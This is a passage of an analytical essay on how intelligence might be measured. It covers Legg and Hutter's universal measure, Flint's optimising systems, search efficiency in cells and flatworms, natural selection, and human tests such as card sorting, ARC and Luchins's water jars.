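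Some environments must have more weight than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would not give a finite total. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think that intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 next. Although 58 is consistent with the first four numbers, it would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

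### Which computer?

Nobody can calculate the full score, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter admit this and suggest replacing C with a measure of complexity that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a test that instead estimates the score from a sample of environments, which it creates by generating random programs on a simple reference computer. The agents that the researchers expected to be more intelligent got higher scores. This shows that one can approximate the measure but, as the paper acknowledges, not that it measures intelligence.

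The choice of reference computer is a more serious difficulty, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose that in the toy example, the program for environment B takes 20 bits on another computer instead of 4. B then has almost no weight, so the generalist's total falls to about 0.1125 and the specialist wins with 0.125, even though neither agent has changed.

Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the reference computer is restricted in some way. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any rule that a computer can follow, however foolish, and construct a reference computer on which the rule scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They do this by giving a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no more reward once the agent breaks it. They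 also show that AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original reference computer, can score close to the minimum on another. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* replies that a simple and natural reference computer should give sensible results. The researchers used the first one they tried, and small modifications to it did not change the overall pattern. This is encouraging, but as they say, it is only one data point. The computers that Leike and Hutter construct are very artificial, so the measure may well work in practice. But there is no generally accepted definition of "natural" that would rule them out, so a score can be no more objective than the choice of computer.

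Simple environments get so much weight that, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. One hundred bits is about 13 characters of ordinary text. Perfect performance in an environment with a complexity of 100 bits adds less than 10⁻³⁰ to the score. Unless the reference computer has a lot of knowledge built in, most problems that people care about, including chess, barely affect the score.

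MIRI suggests giving more weight to goals and environments that matter to people, such as doing science. The resulting measure would be more useful for comparing real systems, but it would depend on human interests.

### Balls, soap films and light

If reaching an optimum were enough for intelligence, some physical systems would be intelligent too. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, a soap film on a wire loop takes the shape with the smallest area, and light takes the quickest path from a lamp to a point under water. If the ball could otherwise have stopped at any of 1,000 equally likely places, reaching the lowest one takes about 10 bits of optimisation power, the same as the baker's best loaf.

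Yudkowsky has a partial reply. If a coin always lands heads, he says, it adds nothing to say that the coin wants to land heads. Talk of optimisation is useful when we can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take. For example, we can predict that Kasparov will beat a beginner without being able to predict his moves. A ball in a smooth valley is different, since we can use physics to predict its whole path. But this test depends on how much the observer knows, because a sufficiently well-informed observer could predict Kasparov's moves too.

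Alex Flint's 2020 essay, *The ground of optimization*, offers a test that does not depend on the observer in this way. Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The starting states from which it succeeds are its *basin of attraction*.

This definition excludes several systems. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit instead of returning to the old one. If someone moves one ball during a billiard shot, all the balls may come to rest in different places. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not bring back spilled water.

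Flint does not discuss light or soap films, but the same test applies to them. Light fails the test because a ray that hits a mirror goes off in a new direction and never turns back towards its old destination. Physicists use the law that light takes the quickest path to compare routes between two points they have already chosen, so the law does not mean that the light is heading for the second point. A soap film passes because it bulges under a gentle puff and then returns to its old shape, although a harder puff will burst it.

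Flint accepts that the ball in the valley also passes. He also counts trees, which grow back after losing a branch, and computers running gradient descent as optimising systems. His example program finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)² with a step size of 0.001. The program can still reach the right answer if someone changes x while it is running, but Flint is wrong that this works for any number the computer can store. If x is changed to −1, the program goes to −1.414. If x is changed to 0, the slope is zero and the program stops there. If x is changed to 30, the next two values are about −78 and 1,800, and the run diverges. The program is an optimising system, but its basin of attraction is much smaller than Flint claims.

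Flint treats being an optimising system as a matter of degree. A barrier across the valley stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over, so the valley with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. Systems also differ in *retargetability*, his term for whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the hill instead, and a small edit to the gradient descent program could make it find the square root of 3. No tiny change to a ball in a valley would send it to a different place.

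Flint's definition therefore answers only part of the objection. It excludes light but still counts soap films and rolling balls as weak optimising systems. Flint is defining optimisation, not intelligence, so this isn't a mistake. To explain why a ball isn't intelligent, supporters of the efficient-search view must also require that an intelligent system work across many goals, since a ball in a valley has only one.

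Gradient descent is harder to exclude in this way, because the same rule works on a very large number of smooth objectives. But somebody has to supply each objective and a way to calculate its slope. An agent in Legg and Hutter's formula receives only observations and rewards, and has to find out which actions lead to reward. Plain gradient descent cannot do this, so it would need to be part of a larger program, and the score would apply to that whole program.

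### Results without recognition

Legg and Hutter's measure does give agents an incentive to recognise failure. Suppose the rewarded action alternates between 1 and 0, starting with 1. The generalist from the toy example plays 0 first, then switches to 1 just as the rewarded action becomes 0. Its rule picks the wrong action every time, so it loses all ten rounds. If a programmer adds a monitor that reverses the rule after four losses in a row, the agent wins the remaining six rounds and scores 0.6.

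An agent that plays 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, whatever happens, earns the full 1.0 in the same environment without detecting anything. Its overall score would be low only because it does worse in other environments. The monitor gets credit only for the rewards that follow from recognising the failure, not for recognising it.

*Universal Intelligence* has a similar example, a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times out of ten, that guess is right only 18 per cent of the time, while guessing two heads is right 81 per cent. Legg and Hutter say that an intelligent agent would realise that the coins were probably biased and change its strategy. Their formula counts only the money won, although their description of the agent sounds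 like the strict argument. MIRI defends counting only results on the grounds that people usually care about how well an AI system performs, not about whether it has some particular internal feature.

Suppose two agents earn the same rewards in every environment, but only one ever recognises that its method has failed. Legg and Hutter's formula gives them the same score, whereas on the strict argument only the agent that recognises failure is intelligent.

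## Search by cells, flatworms and natural selection

Legg and Hutter's formula counts only results, so in principle it also applies to living things without brains. Fields and Levin (2022) take a similar view in biology. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, they argue that all cognitive systems, from single cells to people, share the ability to navigate some space competently.

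Fields and Levin use "space" to mean a collection of states with some notion of distance between them. The familiar example is the three-dimensional space in which an animal moves. But the activity of all the genes in a cell is also a state, and a cell that changes how active its genes are moves to a different point in the space of possible gene activity. A growing limb moves through a space of possible shapes. Fields and Levin think people miss intelligence in these less familiar spaces because they are used to recognising it in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds.

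One of their examples is a tadpole with a scrambled face. As a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes and jaws move to new positions. When these organs start in the wrong places, they take new paths, sometimes overshoot and come back, and the result is a largely normal frog. If each organ simply moved a set distance in a set direction, the frog's face would be scrambled too.

Another example is the kidney tubule of a newt, which several cells normally join to form. When researchers made the cells larger, fewer of them joined, but the tubule was still the usual size. When the cells were very large, a single cell bent around on itself, leaving a channel of the same diameter.

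The tadpole's organs reach the same positions by a different route, which a fixed rule for reducing the distance to a target could explain. The newt is closer to a change of method, because bending one cell is a different mechanism from joining several. But each cell could still be following a single rule, such as bending until the channel is the right width, which has a different result when the cells are large.

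Fields and Levin explain navigation by the general principle that living systems act to reduce the errors in their predictions. They also say that this principle applies to every physical system stable enough to be observed more than once, and they mention a model of the global climate that uses it. The principle therefore cannot distinguish cognitive systems from other systems. That distinction depends on how competently a system navigates, so drawing it requires a measure of competence.

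### Five parts and a ratio

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose search efficiency, K, as the measure. They first extend Newell and Simon's idea of a problem space to five parts:

P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩

They apply this to an amoeba crawling towards a chemical signal and to a flatworm regrowing its head.

| Part | Meaning | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, states | The search space | Positions on the cell's membrane, divided into about 500 patches | Numbers of each cell type and voltages along the body |
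| O, operators | The possible moves, each with a cost | Pushing out a pseudopod, a bulge about 3 micrometres long | Dividing cells, moving them and changing gene activity |
| C, constraints | Moves that are physically impossible | Bulges that would tear the cell's outer layer | Rules that determine which end becomes the head |
| E, evaluation | The objective | Energy used per unit of distance | Difference from the normal shape |
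| H, horizon | The number of steps the system looks ahead | About 1 | About 22,000 |

The search efficiency is then

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by a random walk through the space, and τ_agent is the average cost by the organism's own method. A K of 0 means that the organism does no better than chance.

The horizons depend on an arbitrary choice of time step, so the large difference between them may not reflect a difference in foresight. Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate each horizon by dividing a natural delay by a time step. For the amoeba, they divide the third of a second that the signal takes to diffuse across the cell by a step of 0.3 seconds. For the flatworm, they divide a six-hour phase in the division of its stem cells by a step of one second. With a step of one hour, the flatworm's horizon would be 6. A six-hour delay also doesn't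 show that anything looks six hours ahead. Chis-Ciure and Levin call such estimates educated guesses, and the horizon, H, does not appear in the formula for K.

They include constraints, objectives and horizons in the problem space because organisms often change these, and they regard this ability as a distinctive sign of biological intelligence. The requirement in the strict argument is very similar. But K compares an organism with a random walk in the same, fixed problem space. Changing a constraint therefore counts towards K only if somebody redefines the space to include that change as a move, as with Romeo's letter to Juliet.

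Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that K adds up across the stages of a search, provided the ratios for the stages multiply. The ratios often do not multiply. Suppose an animal looks for water and then for food, and each search would take 100 minutes at random but takes 10 in practice. Each search has a K of 1. Together they would take 200 minutes at random but take 20 in practice, so K for the pair is still 1, not 2.

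### An amoeba and a rule on a line

The amoeba is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, and in the worked example it has to cover 100 micrometres, a tenth of a millimetre or about ten times its own length. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the time for a random walk as L²/D, where L is the distance and D measures how quickly an undirected cell spreads out. With D between 30 and 40 square micrometres per minute, the random walk takes between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds. They say that an amoeba following the signal takes about 100 seconds. Using the middle of the range,

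K = log₁₀(17,500 / 100) ≈ 2.2

The figure of 100 seconds looks too low, since it requires a speed of 60 micrometres per minute. Chis-Ciure and Levin elsewhere cite measurements that the cell pushes out a pseudopod of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If each one carried the cell forward by its full length, the speed would be 12 micrometres per minute and the journey would take 500 seconds. K would then be about 1.5, and the amoeba would still be 35 times faster than chance, rather than 175 times.

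A very simple program can have a K close to the amoeba's. On a line of 100 steps with the target at the far end, a program that always steps towards the target arrives after 100 steps. A random walker, which goes forwards or backwards with equal probability except at the start, where it can only go forwards, needs an average of 100², or 10,000, steps. The program's K is therefore log₁₀(10,000/100) = 2. A ball rolling down a smooth slope to the same target would have a similar score.

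Even here, K depends heavily on the baseline. If the random walker could also wander any distance behind the start, its average time would be infinite, and so would the program's K.

K also rises with the length of the line. On a line of 1,000 steps, the same program needs 1,000 steps and the random walker needs a million, so K is 3. By the same formula, the amoeba's K would rise by 1 if its target were ten times further away and its speed stayed the same. In both cases a longer task gives the same method a higher score, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K controls for the difficulty of the task.

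Their verbal definition of intelligence is stricter than the formula. It requires the capacity to search effectively "despite unforeseen obstacles", in the spirit of William James. They represent an obstacle as an extra forbidden move that the organism discovers only when the obstacle is within its horizon. The amoeba's calculation includes no such obstacle, so we can't infer from its K of 2.2 what the amoeba would do at a wall.

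K can reflect a failure if it is calculated on the right problem. On the 5 by 5 grid with a wall, the robot that moves only to squares closer to the goal never arrives. Its cost is infinite, so it scores worse than a random walk, which gets there eventually. To detect such failures, researchers would have to recalculate K with obstacles in place. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* makes this kind of test more central. It estimates a system's intelligence by how well the system reaches the best regions of a space without getting caught at a local maximum. A dog avoids getting caught in this way when it moves away from its goal to get round a fence.

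K is probably most useful for comparing the same cell under two conditions. Fields and Levin expect a cell that runs short of energy to search less and less well, until it moves at random. If researchers timed the cell over the same course before and after it ran short, they could calculate how far K had fallen without agreeing on a baseline, because the baseline would cancel out.

### Slime moulds

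Some experiments put walls in the way of a single cell. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a cell large enough to see, and it moves by growing in one direction and withdrawing from another. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let pieces of it merge and fill a small maze, then put food at two points with four possible routes between them. The slime mould withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until it formed a thick tube along the shortest route, or close to it.

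This is an impressive result for a single cell, but the slime mould already filled the whole maze when the food arrived. It only had to remove the parts it did not need, and did not have to find its way round an unexpected wall. Breadth-first search also covers the available squares before it produces a route.

In 2010 Atsushi Tero and colleagues laid out 36 pieces of food in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo and let a slime mould spread from the position of Tokyo. The mould connected the food with a network of tubes that was comparable to the real railway network in efficiency, resistance to breaks and, allowing for scale, total length. The researchers reproduced such networks with a mathematical model that applies a fixed rule to each tube separately, thickening those that carry more fluid and shrinking the others.

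A slime mould can also change its response to an obstacle. Open Forum's *Unraveling the riddle of cognition* describes an experiment by Audrey Dussutour, who put oatmeal at the far end of a bridge lined with caffeine, which slime moulds avoid. The slime moulds spent days looking for another way across before they went over the caffeine. They soon stopped avoiding it, and they still didn't avoid it after a year in suspended animation.

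Psychologists call such a loss of response *habituation*. It let the slime moulds reach food that their original behaviour had kept from them, so they changed more than their path. But a rule that weakens the avoidance each time nothing bad happens would produce the same behaviour, without the slime mould having to recognise that avoiding caffeine was a poor method.

### A flatworm in barium

Chis-Ciure and Levin's other example, a flatworm's adaptation to barium, is much more surprising. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) put the flatworm *Dugesia japonica* in barium chloride. Barium blocks the channels through which potassium enters and leaves cells. About 83 per cent of the worms lost their heads within three days. New tissue began to appear after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads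 that could tolerate barium.

The worms lost this tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, and a second exposure to barium destroyed their heads within a day. Fields and Levin point out that these worms don't encounter barium in the wild, so natural selection can't have prepared them for it specifically. They also say the worms' cells divide too slowly for the tolerance to have come from random changes that helped a few rare cells, which then multiplied and replaced the others.

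Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate K as follows:

1. About 2,700 gene transcripts (copies of genes that a cell makes when it uses them) were more or less abundant in the new heads.
2. Suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of them. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten out of 2,700.
3. The worm has about 100,000 stem cells. Suppose that each tries a new combination every 30 hours.
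4. Trying every combination once would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 190 billion billion years.
5. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

The calculation in effect assumes that only one combination works. If many do, a random search finds one of them sooner. K falls by 3 if a thousand combinations work, and by 6 if a million do.

| Share of combinations that work | K |
|---|---|
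| Only one in the whole space | 21.3 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 13.5 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 5.5 |
| 1 in 3 million | 0 |

In the last row, 100,000 cells make about 3 million attempts in 37 days, so a random search would take as long as the worm did, and K is 0. The value of 21 therefore depends on an assumed share that nobody has measured.

The other assumptions also have large effects on K. If tolerance needed five genes instead of ten, K would be about 9, and if it needed 20, K would be about 44. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative, partly because they let the random searcher choose only among genes that are known to respond. This is fair, since the worm had no such list. If the searcher had to choose ten genes from all of the nearly 40,000, K would be about 33.

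More recent data would reduce K. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, repeated the experiment and examined worms individually. They found only 132 genes whose activity differed between barium-adapted worms and intact ones. Choosing ten from 132 gives a K of about 8. Of these genes, 42 also differed in worms that had regrown from tail pieces without barium, and leaving them out reduces K to about 6. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the earlier one measured gene activity in heads and the later one in whole worms. But the earlier experiment did not separate the effects of barium from those of regrowing a head.

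In one part of the 2026 experiment, some worms had regrown their heads after 16 days. Using 16 days instead of 37 raises K by less than 0.4, so K depends far more on how one counts the combinations than on how quickly the worm recovers. Some worms also died in the barium. Kapsetaki and colleagues analysed only those that had fully regenerated, so the recovery times make the search look more reliable than it was.

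The new data count against one kind of random search, in which many combinations work and each worm finds one by chance. Among 12 worms kept separately, Kapsetaki and colleagues found one pattern of gene activity in ten and a second in the other two, although they caution that two worms are too few to establish a separate pattern. The worms should have differed more if each had found its own solution by chance. Worms that lived alone and worms in groups of 30 also had nearly the same gene activity, with only two transcripts differing consistently, so the worms apparently do not learn the solution from each other.

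Fields and Levin suggest that the cells might respond to barium as one instance of a more general problem, a change in the voltage across their membranes, for which they already have a response. They call this "a very primitive form of meta-cognition", but say that nobody yet knows how the worms do it.

If they are right, the worm works rather like Rice's selection rule, which picks an algorithm from a few features of the problem. The worm would never have searched through 10²⁷ combinations, and its high K would mostly reflect a solution that evolution had already supplied. It would respond differently to a changed problem, which is part of what the strict argument requires, but its cells would only need to detect a voltage, not the failure of their usual method. Levin is an author of both barium studies and of the measure, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

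### Is natural selection intelligent?

Even if evolution supplied the worm's solution, Yudkowsky does not consider evolution an intelligent searcher. He describes it as the limiting case of a designer with zero intelligence. He accepts that natural selection works across many domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it works by running millions of real experiments, while a person can rule out whole classes of possibilities by thinking about them.

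He also rejects the argument that evolution must be intelligent because it produced people. Deep Blue's programmers could not play chess as well as Deep Blue, and the formula that adjusted a neural network's weights does not have the trained network's abilities.

On Chis-Ciure and Levin's scale, however, a random walk scores zero, and natural selection can score much higher. Suppose an organism has 20 features, each either right or wrong, and starts with ten wrong. Each offspring differs from its parent in one feature chosen at random, and replaces the parent only if it is better. On average, this process needs about 59 offspring to get all 20 features right. Random guessing needs about a million attempts, so selection has a K of about 4.3.

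This works because every correct feature is useful by itself. If the organism gained nothing until all 20 were right, no single change would make an offspring better than its parent. Since an offspring replaces its parent only if it is better, the organism would never change, and selection would do worse than random guessing, which eventually succeeds. If an offspring could also replace an equally good parent, the features would change at random, and K would be about 0. Ashby's homeostat has the same difficulty when all its units need the right setting at once. Yudkowsky's verdict is therefore too harsh as a claim about search efficiency on every landscape, though it is more reasonable as a claim about foresight, which selection does not have on any landscape.

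Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution can also learn. Natural selection changes how organisms develop, and this affects which variations appear in later generations. If two traits have repeatedly been useful together, selection can favour genes that link them. Watson and Szathmáry compare this to how a neural network learns which features tend to occur together.

For example, suppose that a mutation lengthens an animal's left leg in one birth in 1,000, and a separate mutation lengthens the right leg equally often. If legs of different lengths are a serious handicap, the animal needs both mutations at once, which happens in one birth in a million. If a single gene comes to control both legs, a mutation that lengthens them together might occur in one birth in 1,000. When conditions later favour longer legs, the search is a thousand times quicker, which adds 3 to K.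 The link is useful only if future conditions, like past ones, favour legs of equal length. A similar link between claws would hinder a crab that would do better with one large claw.

This weakens Yudkowsky's contrast between evolution and a person who can generalise about possibilities. Selection itself does not generalise, but it builds developmental links that can restrict the search to the kinds of variation that have worked before.

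Evolution has also changed how it searches. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave sexual reproduction and the regulation of mutation rates under stress as examples. Sex can combine useful mutations from two parents in one offspring. An organism that mutates more under stress produces more variations when its present form is doing badly, much as a homeostat changes its settings when a magnet swings too far.

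These are changes of method, and in the second case a sign of failure triggers the change. But nothing in evolution had to recognise that the earlier method was unsuitable, because lineages with the new method left more descendants. Natural selection remains the fixed rule at the top, as in the stacks of switching rules, so it can meet the strict argument's standard only if a machine with a fixed rule at the top can meet it too.

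### Critics of cognition without brains

Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate the objection that organisms obviously beat random search, so measuring the advantage adds little. They reply that researchers can calculate K, compare it across species and test it statistically. This is true when the species face the same problem. But the amoeba's K of 2.2 is for crossing a distance and the flatworm's 21 is for choosing a combination of genes, so the difference does not show that the flatworm is more intelligent. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as the random baseline, and consider it a strength that using the measure requires researchers to state their assumptions.

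Chis-Ciure and Levin also respond to three published criticisms of *basal cognition*, the study of cognition in simple organisms. In one of them, Loy and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on associative learning, in which an organism learns to connect two events, as Pavlov's dogs connected a bell with food. They concluded that the evidence in single-celled organisms has clear limitations and that others could not reproduce some of the results. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that the experiments are difficult and welcome the correction. They add that there is no sharp boundary between simple learning and cognition, because the same neural circuits can support both.

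This criticism does not affect K for the amoeba, which can follow a chemical signal without learning anything. It also does not directly affect the caffeine experiment, because habituation involves a single repeated event. It is more of a problem for the wider claim that single cells have most of the abilities that psychologists study in animals.

Figdor (2022) objects to what she calls the "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". She thinks biologists should identify a cognitive ability by its evolutionary history and the structures that carry it out, as well as by what it achieves. A bat's wing and a fly's wing both allow flight, but they evolved separately from different parts, so someone who knows how one works could easily be wrong about the other. Similarly, a cell and a person may both select one option from several without having the same ability to decide.

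Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that saying a cell "decides" is a claim about which tools help researchers to predict and control it, so psychological vocabulary is justified if methods from psychology lead to new discoveries about cells. They also say that K is tied to the biology of each organism because its costs can be physical quantities such as energy, but they measure cost in seconds in both of their worked cases. Usefulness is a good reason to try a method, but it does not show that two abilities are of the same kind, which is what Figdor asks.

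Adams (2018) argues that researchers in basal cognition use words such as "learning" and "memory" in a weaker sense than usual but draw conclusions that require the usual sense. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, he holds that real cognition requires internal states that represent things. The system must also be able to represent the same thing in different ways, as a person can think of Venus as the morning star or the evening star, and its representations must be able to be wrong.

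Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with another flatworm experiment. After researchers altered the pattern of voltages in a worm's body, the worm still had one head and looked normal. But when they cut it, the pieces grew into two-headed worms, and did so again after later cuts. Because the voltage pattern did not match the worm's current body, Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret it as a memory of the body to build after an injury, and therefore as a representation of something that does not yet exist.

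The experiment shows that the worm stores a target that researchers can rewrite. A thermostat also stores a target that people can change. Its setting can be 20 degrees while the room is at 15, and a faulty sensor can make it "wrong" about the temperature. Fields and Levin say that any system that maintains a fixed condition needs a memory to store its target. Chis-Ciure and Levin can accept a little cognition in a thermostat, since they allow that cognition may begin in networks of molecules or even in materials. Adams could use the thermostat to argue that a stored target is not enough for cognition. The two-headed worms do not show that a worm can represent one target in two different ways.

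## How tests change the problem, and how people and animals do

Search efficiency measures how well an organism solves one problem, but not what it would do if the problem changed. To find that out, researchers have to change the problem and watch, as psychologists have done with people since the 1920s.

### A rule that changes without warning

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, four cards lie face up on a table. They show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. A volunteer takes more cards from a pack and puts each one below one of the four. The tester doesn't explain how to match them and says only "right" or "wrong". If the rule is colour, a card with three red circles belongs below the red triangle. After the volunteer has placed ten cards in a row correctly, the tester changes the rule to shape without announcing it,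 so the same card now belongs below the four blue circles.

The tester counts *perseverative errors*, which come from continuing to sort by the old rule. The first is unavoidable, because the volunteer learns that the rule has changed only by being told "wrong". If the old rule was colour, that leaves shape and number, so a volunteer who knows the three possible rules and reasons perfectly makes at most two errors after each change.

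The tester has to decide how much to change. In card sorting, only the rule for a correct answer changes, while the cards and permitted moves stay the same. If a volunteer's method is to try rules until one works, this is a first-degree change, like a new destination for the route planner. If the method is to match colours, it is a third-degree change, because matching colours still gives an answer for every card but most of the answers are wrong.

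The tester also has to decide whether to announce the change, though announcing it helps less than one might expect. In a simpler card test for young children, many three-year-olds still sort by the old rule after the experimenter tells them the new one. Similarly, babies who have found a toy several times in one place tend to reach there again even after someone hides it in another.

Prior knowledge also affects the result, since a volunteer who has read about the card test will expect the rule to change. Crooks and McNeil (2009) excluded 16 students who had already heard of a different test of this kind, which they used in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. The amount of practice with the old rule may also matter. They found that it did in their test, but they cite a study of the children's card test that found no such effect.

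The tester must also choose a standard for passing. Suppose a volunteer makes eight errors after the rule changes and then sorts perfectly by shape. The volunteer passes if the standard is only to find the new rule, but fails if the limit is two errors.

### False passes and false failures

A short program could get an excellent score on the card test. It sorts by colour until the tester says "wrong", then by shape until the next "wrong", then by number, and then by colour again. It never makes more than two errors after a change. But this is a false pass, because the programmer knew which rules were possible and built in the switching between them. If the tester started to reward putting each card on the smallest pile, the program would just keep cycling through its three rules.

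In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that could solve geometric puzzles of a kind used in intelligence tests. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that developers can work out the general solution to such puzzles themselves and write it into a program, in which case the developers are in effect taking the test. He distinguishes *system-centric generalisation*, the ability to handle situations new to the system, from *developer-aware generalisation*, the ability to handle situations also new to its developers. To measure the second, a tester has to keep the tasks secret from both the system and its developers.

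A test can also produce a false failure. A robot with a black-and-white camera would do badly whenever the rule depended on colour, even if it immediately noticed every failure and tried every rule it could follow. Or a system may be unable to make a necessary move, like a dog that knows the gate is the way out but can't work the latch.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet thinks most tests of AI measure the wrong thing. They measure *skill*, or performance on a given task, which developers can raise as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and can probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill does not support the same conclusion, because its programmers may have supplied the knowledge.

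Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Apart from the skill itself, his measure uses three quantities:

- Prior knowledge is the relevant information that the system starts with.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training, as long as it is new to the system.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the simplest solution to the training examples falls short of what the system will need later.

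He illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. But the next point, −0.1, is also labelled "true". A learner that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get this right, although its program would be longer than the simple rule.

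For a single task, the measure is roughly

score = skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full version averages this over a chosen range of tasks and gives more weight to tasks that people value more. Chollet expresses the three quantities as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

Suppose this program is 100 bits long, and two learners both end up solving the task perfectly, with a skill of 1. Each starts with 20 of those bits, gets another 40 from the training examples, and has to work out the remaining 40 by generalising. The fast learner takes in the examples the first time it sees them. The slow learner has to see them three times, and the formula counts them as experience each time because they are still new to that learner.

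| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.29 |

A program with the whole solution built in would score zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise.

Chollet differs most here from those who count only results. He would give credit to the tigers in Yudkowsky's example that learned to suspect the poisoned meat, but not to those born disliking it.

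His account also changes which part of an AI system we should assess. He treats the procedure that trains a network as the intelligent system, and the finished network as its product. By this standard, a training procedure based on gradient descent is not very intelligent if it needs a million examples to learn what a person with similar prior knowledge learns from three.

Chollet's measure indirectly rewards a learner for recognising that its method has failed, although he does not require this recognition. A learner that drops a bad method after one failure will usually need less experience than one that drops it after 50.

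Nobody can calculate the exact score, for the same reason as with Legg and Hutter's formula. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar prior knowledge, setting a level of skill that all of them can reach, and comparing how much experience each one needs to reach it. He also designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees about three examples of how one grid turns into another, then gets three attempts to apply the same rule to a new grid. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles secret. He tried to limit the knowledge they require to what people are born with, such as the ideas that objects persist and can be counted.

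*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning shows intelligence, but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. This seems right about how people ordinarily use the word. A doctor who took 20 years to become excellent at diagnosis may not have learned efficiently, but most of her patients would call her intelligent.

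Chollet partly answered this criticism in advance by saying that his definition was meant to be useful for research, not to be the "one true" definition. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also thinks we should ask whether a definition is satisfactory rather than whether it is true. He compares six definitions, including learning efficiency, and prefers one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. The criticism therefore limits what we can learn about intelligence in general from Chollet's measure, but the measure can still be a good way to compare learners.

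### Water jars

Success with a method can make people slower to abandon it. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with problems about measuring water. In one of them, described in Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units in B. The method is therefore B − A − 2C.

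After several problems that required the same long method, volunteers got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that in one of Luchins's studies, first-year college students used the long method in 77 per cent of cases on the first two problems that allowed a shorter one.

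A later problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The long method gives 42, so only the short method, 28 − 3, works. This tests whether people can abandon a method that has failed, whereas the problem with 23, 49 and 3 tests only whether they notice a better method, because the old one still works.

In terms of metareasoning, it may even be reasonable not to look for the short method. Shulman points out that someone who has practised the long method can apply it in a few seconds, and might take longer to stop and find another.

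Crooks and McNeil tested how the amount of practice affects the result. They gave each of 81 students between 0 and 40 problems that required the long method, then two that allowed either method, and then the problem with 28, 76 and 3.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both problems that allowed it | Solved the problem that required it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
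| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem was enough to make most students miss the short method when the long one also worked. They were much better at abandoning the long method when it failed, and everyone who had done five or ten practice problems succeeded. But after 40 practice problems, most students could not find 28 − 3, which was easier than the problems they had just solved. The groups were small (43 per cent was six students out of 14), and the downward trend in the last column was only just statistically significant.

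According to one theory, enough practice should make a method automatic, freeing people to consider whether to use it. Crooks and McNeil found no sign that people regained this flexibility, at least with up to 40 problems.

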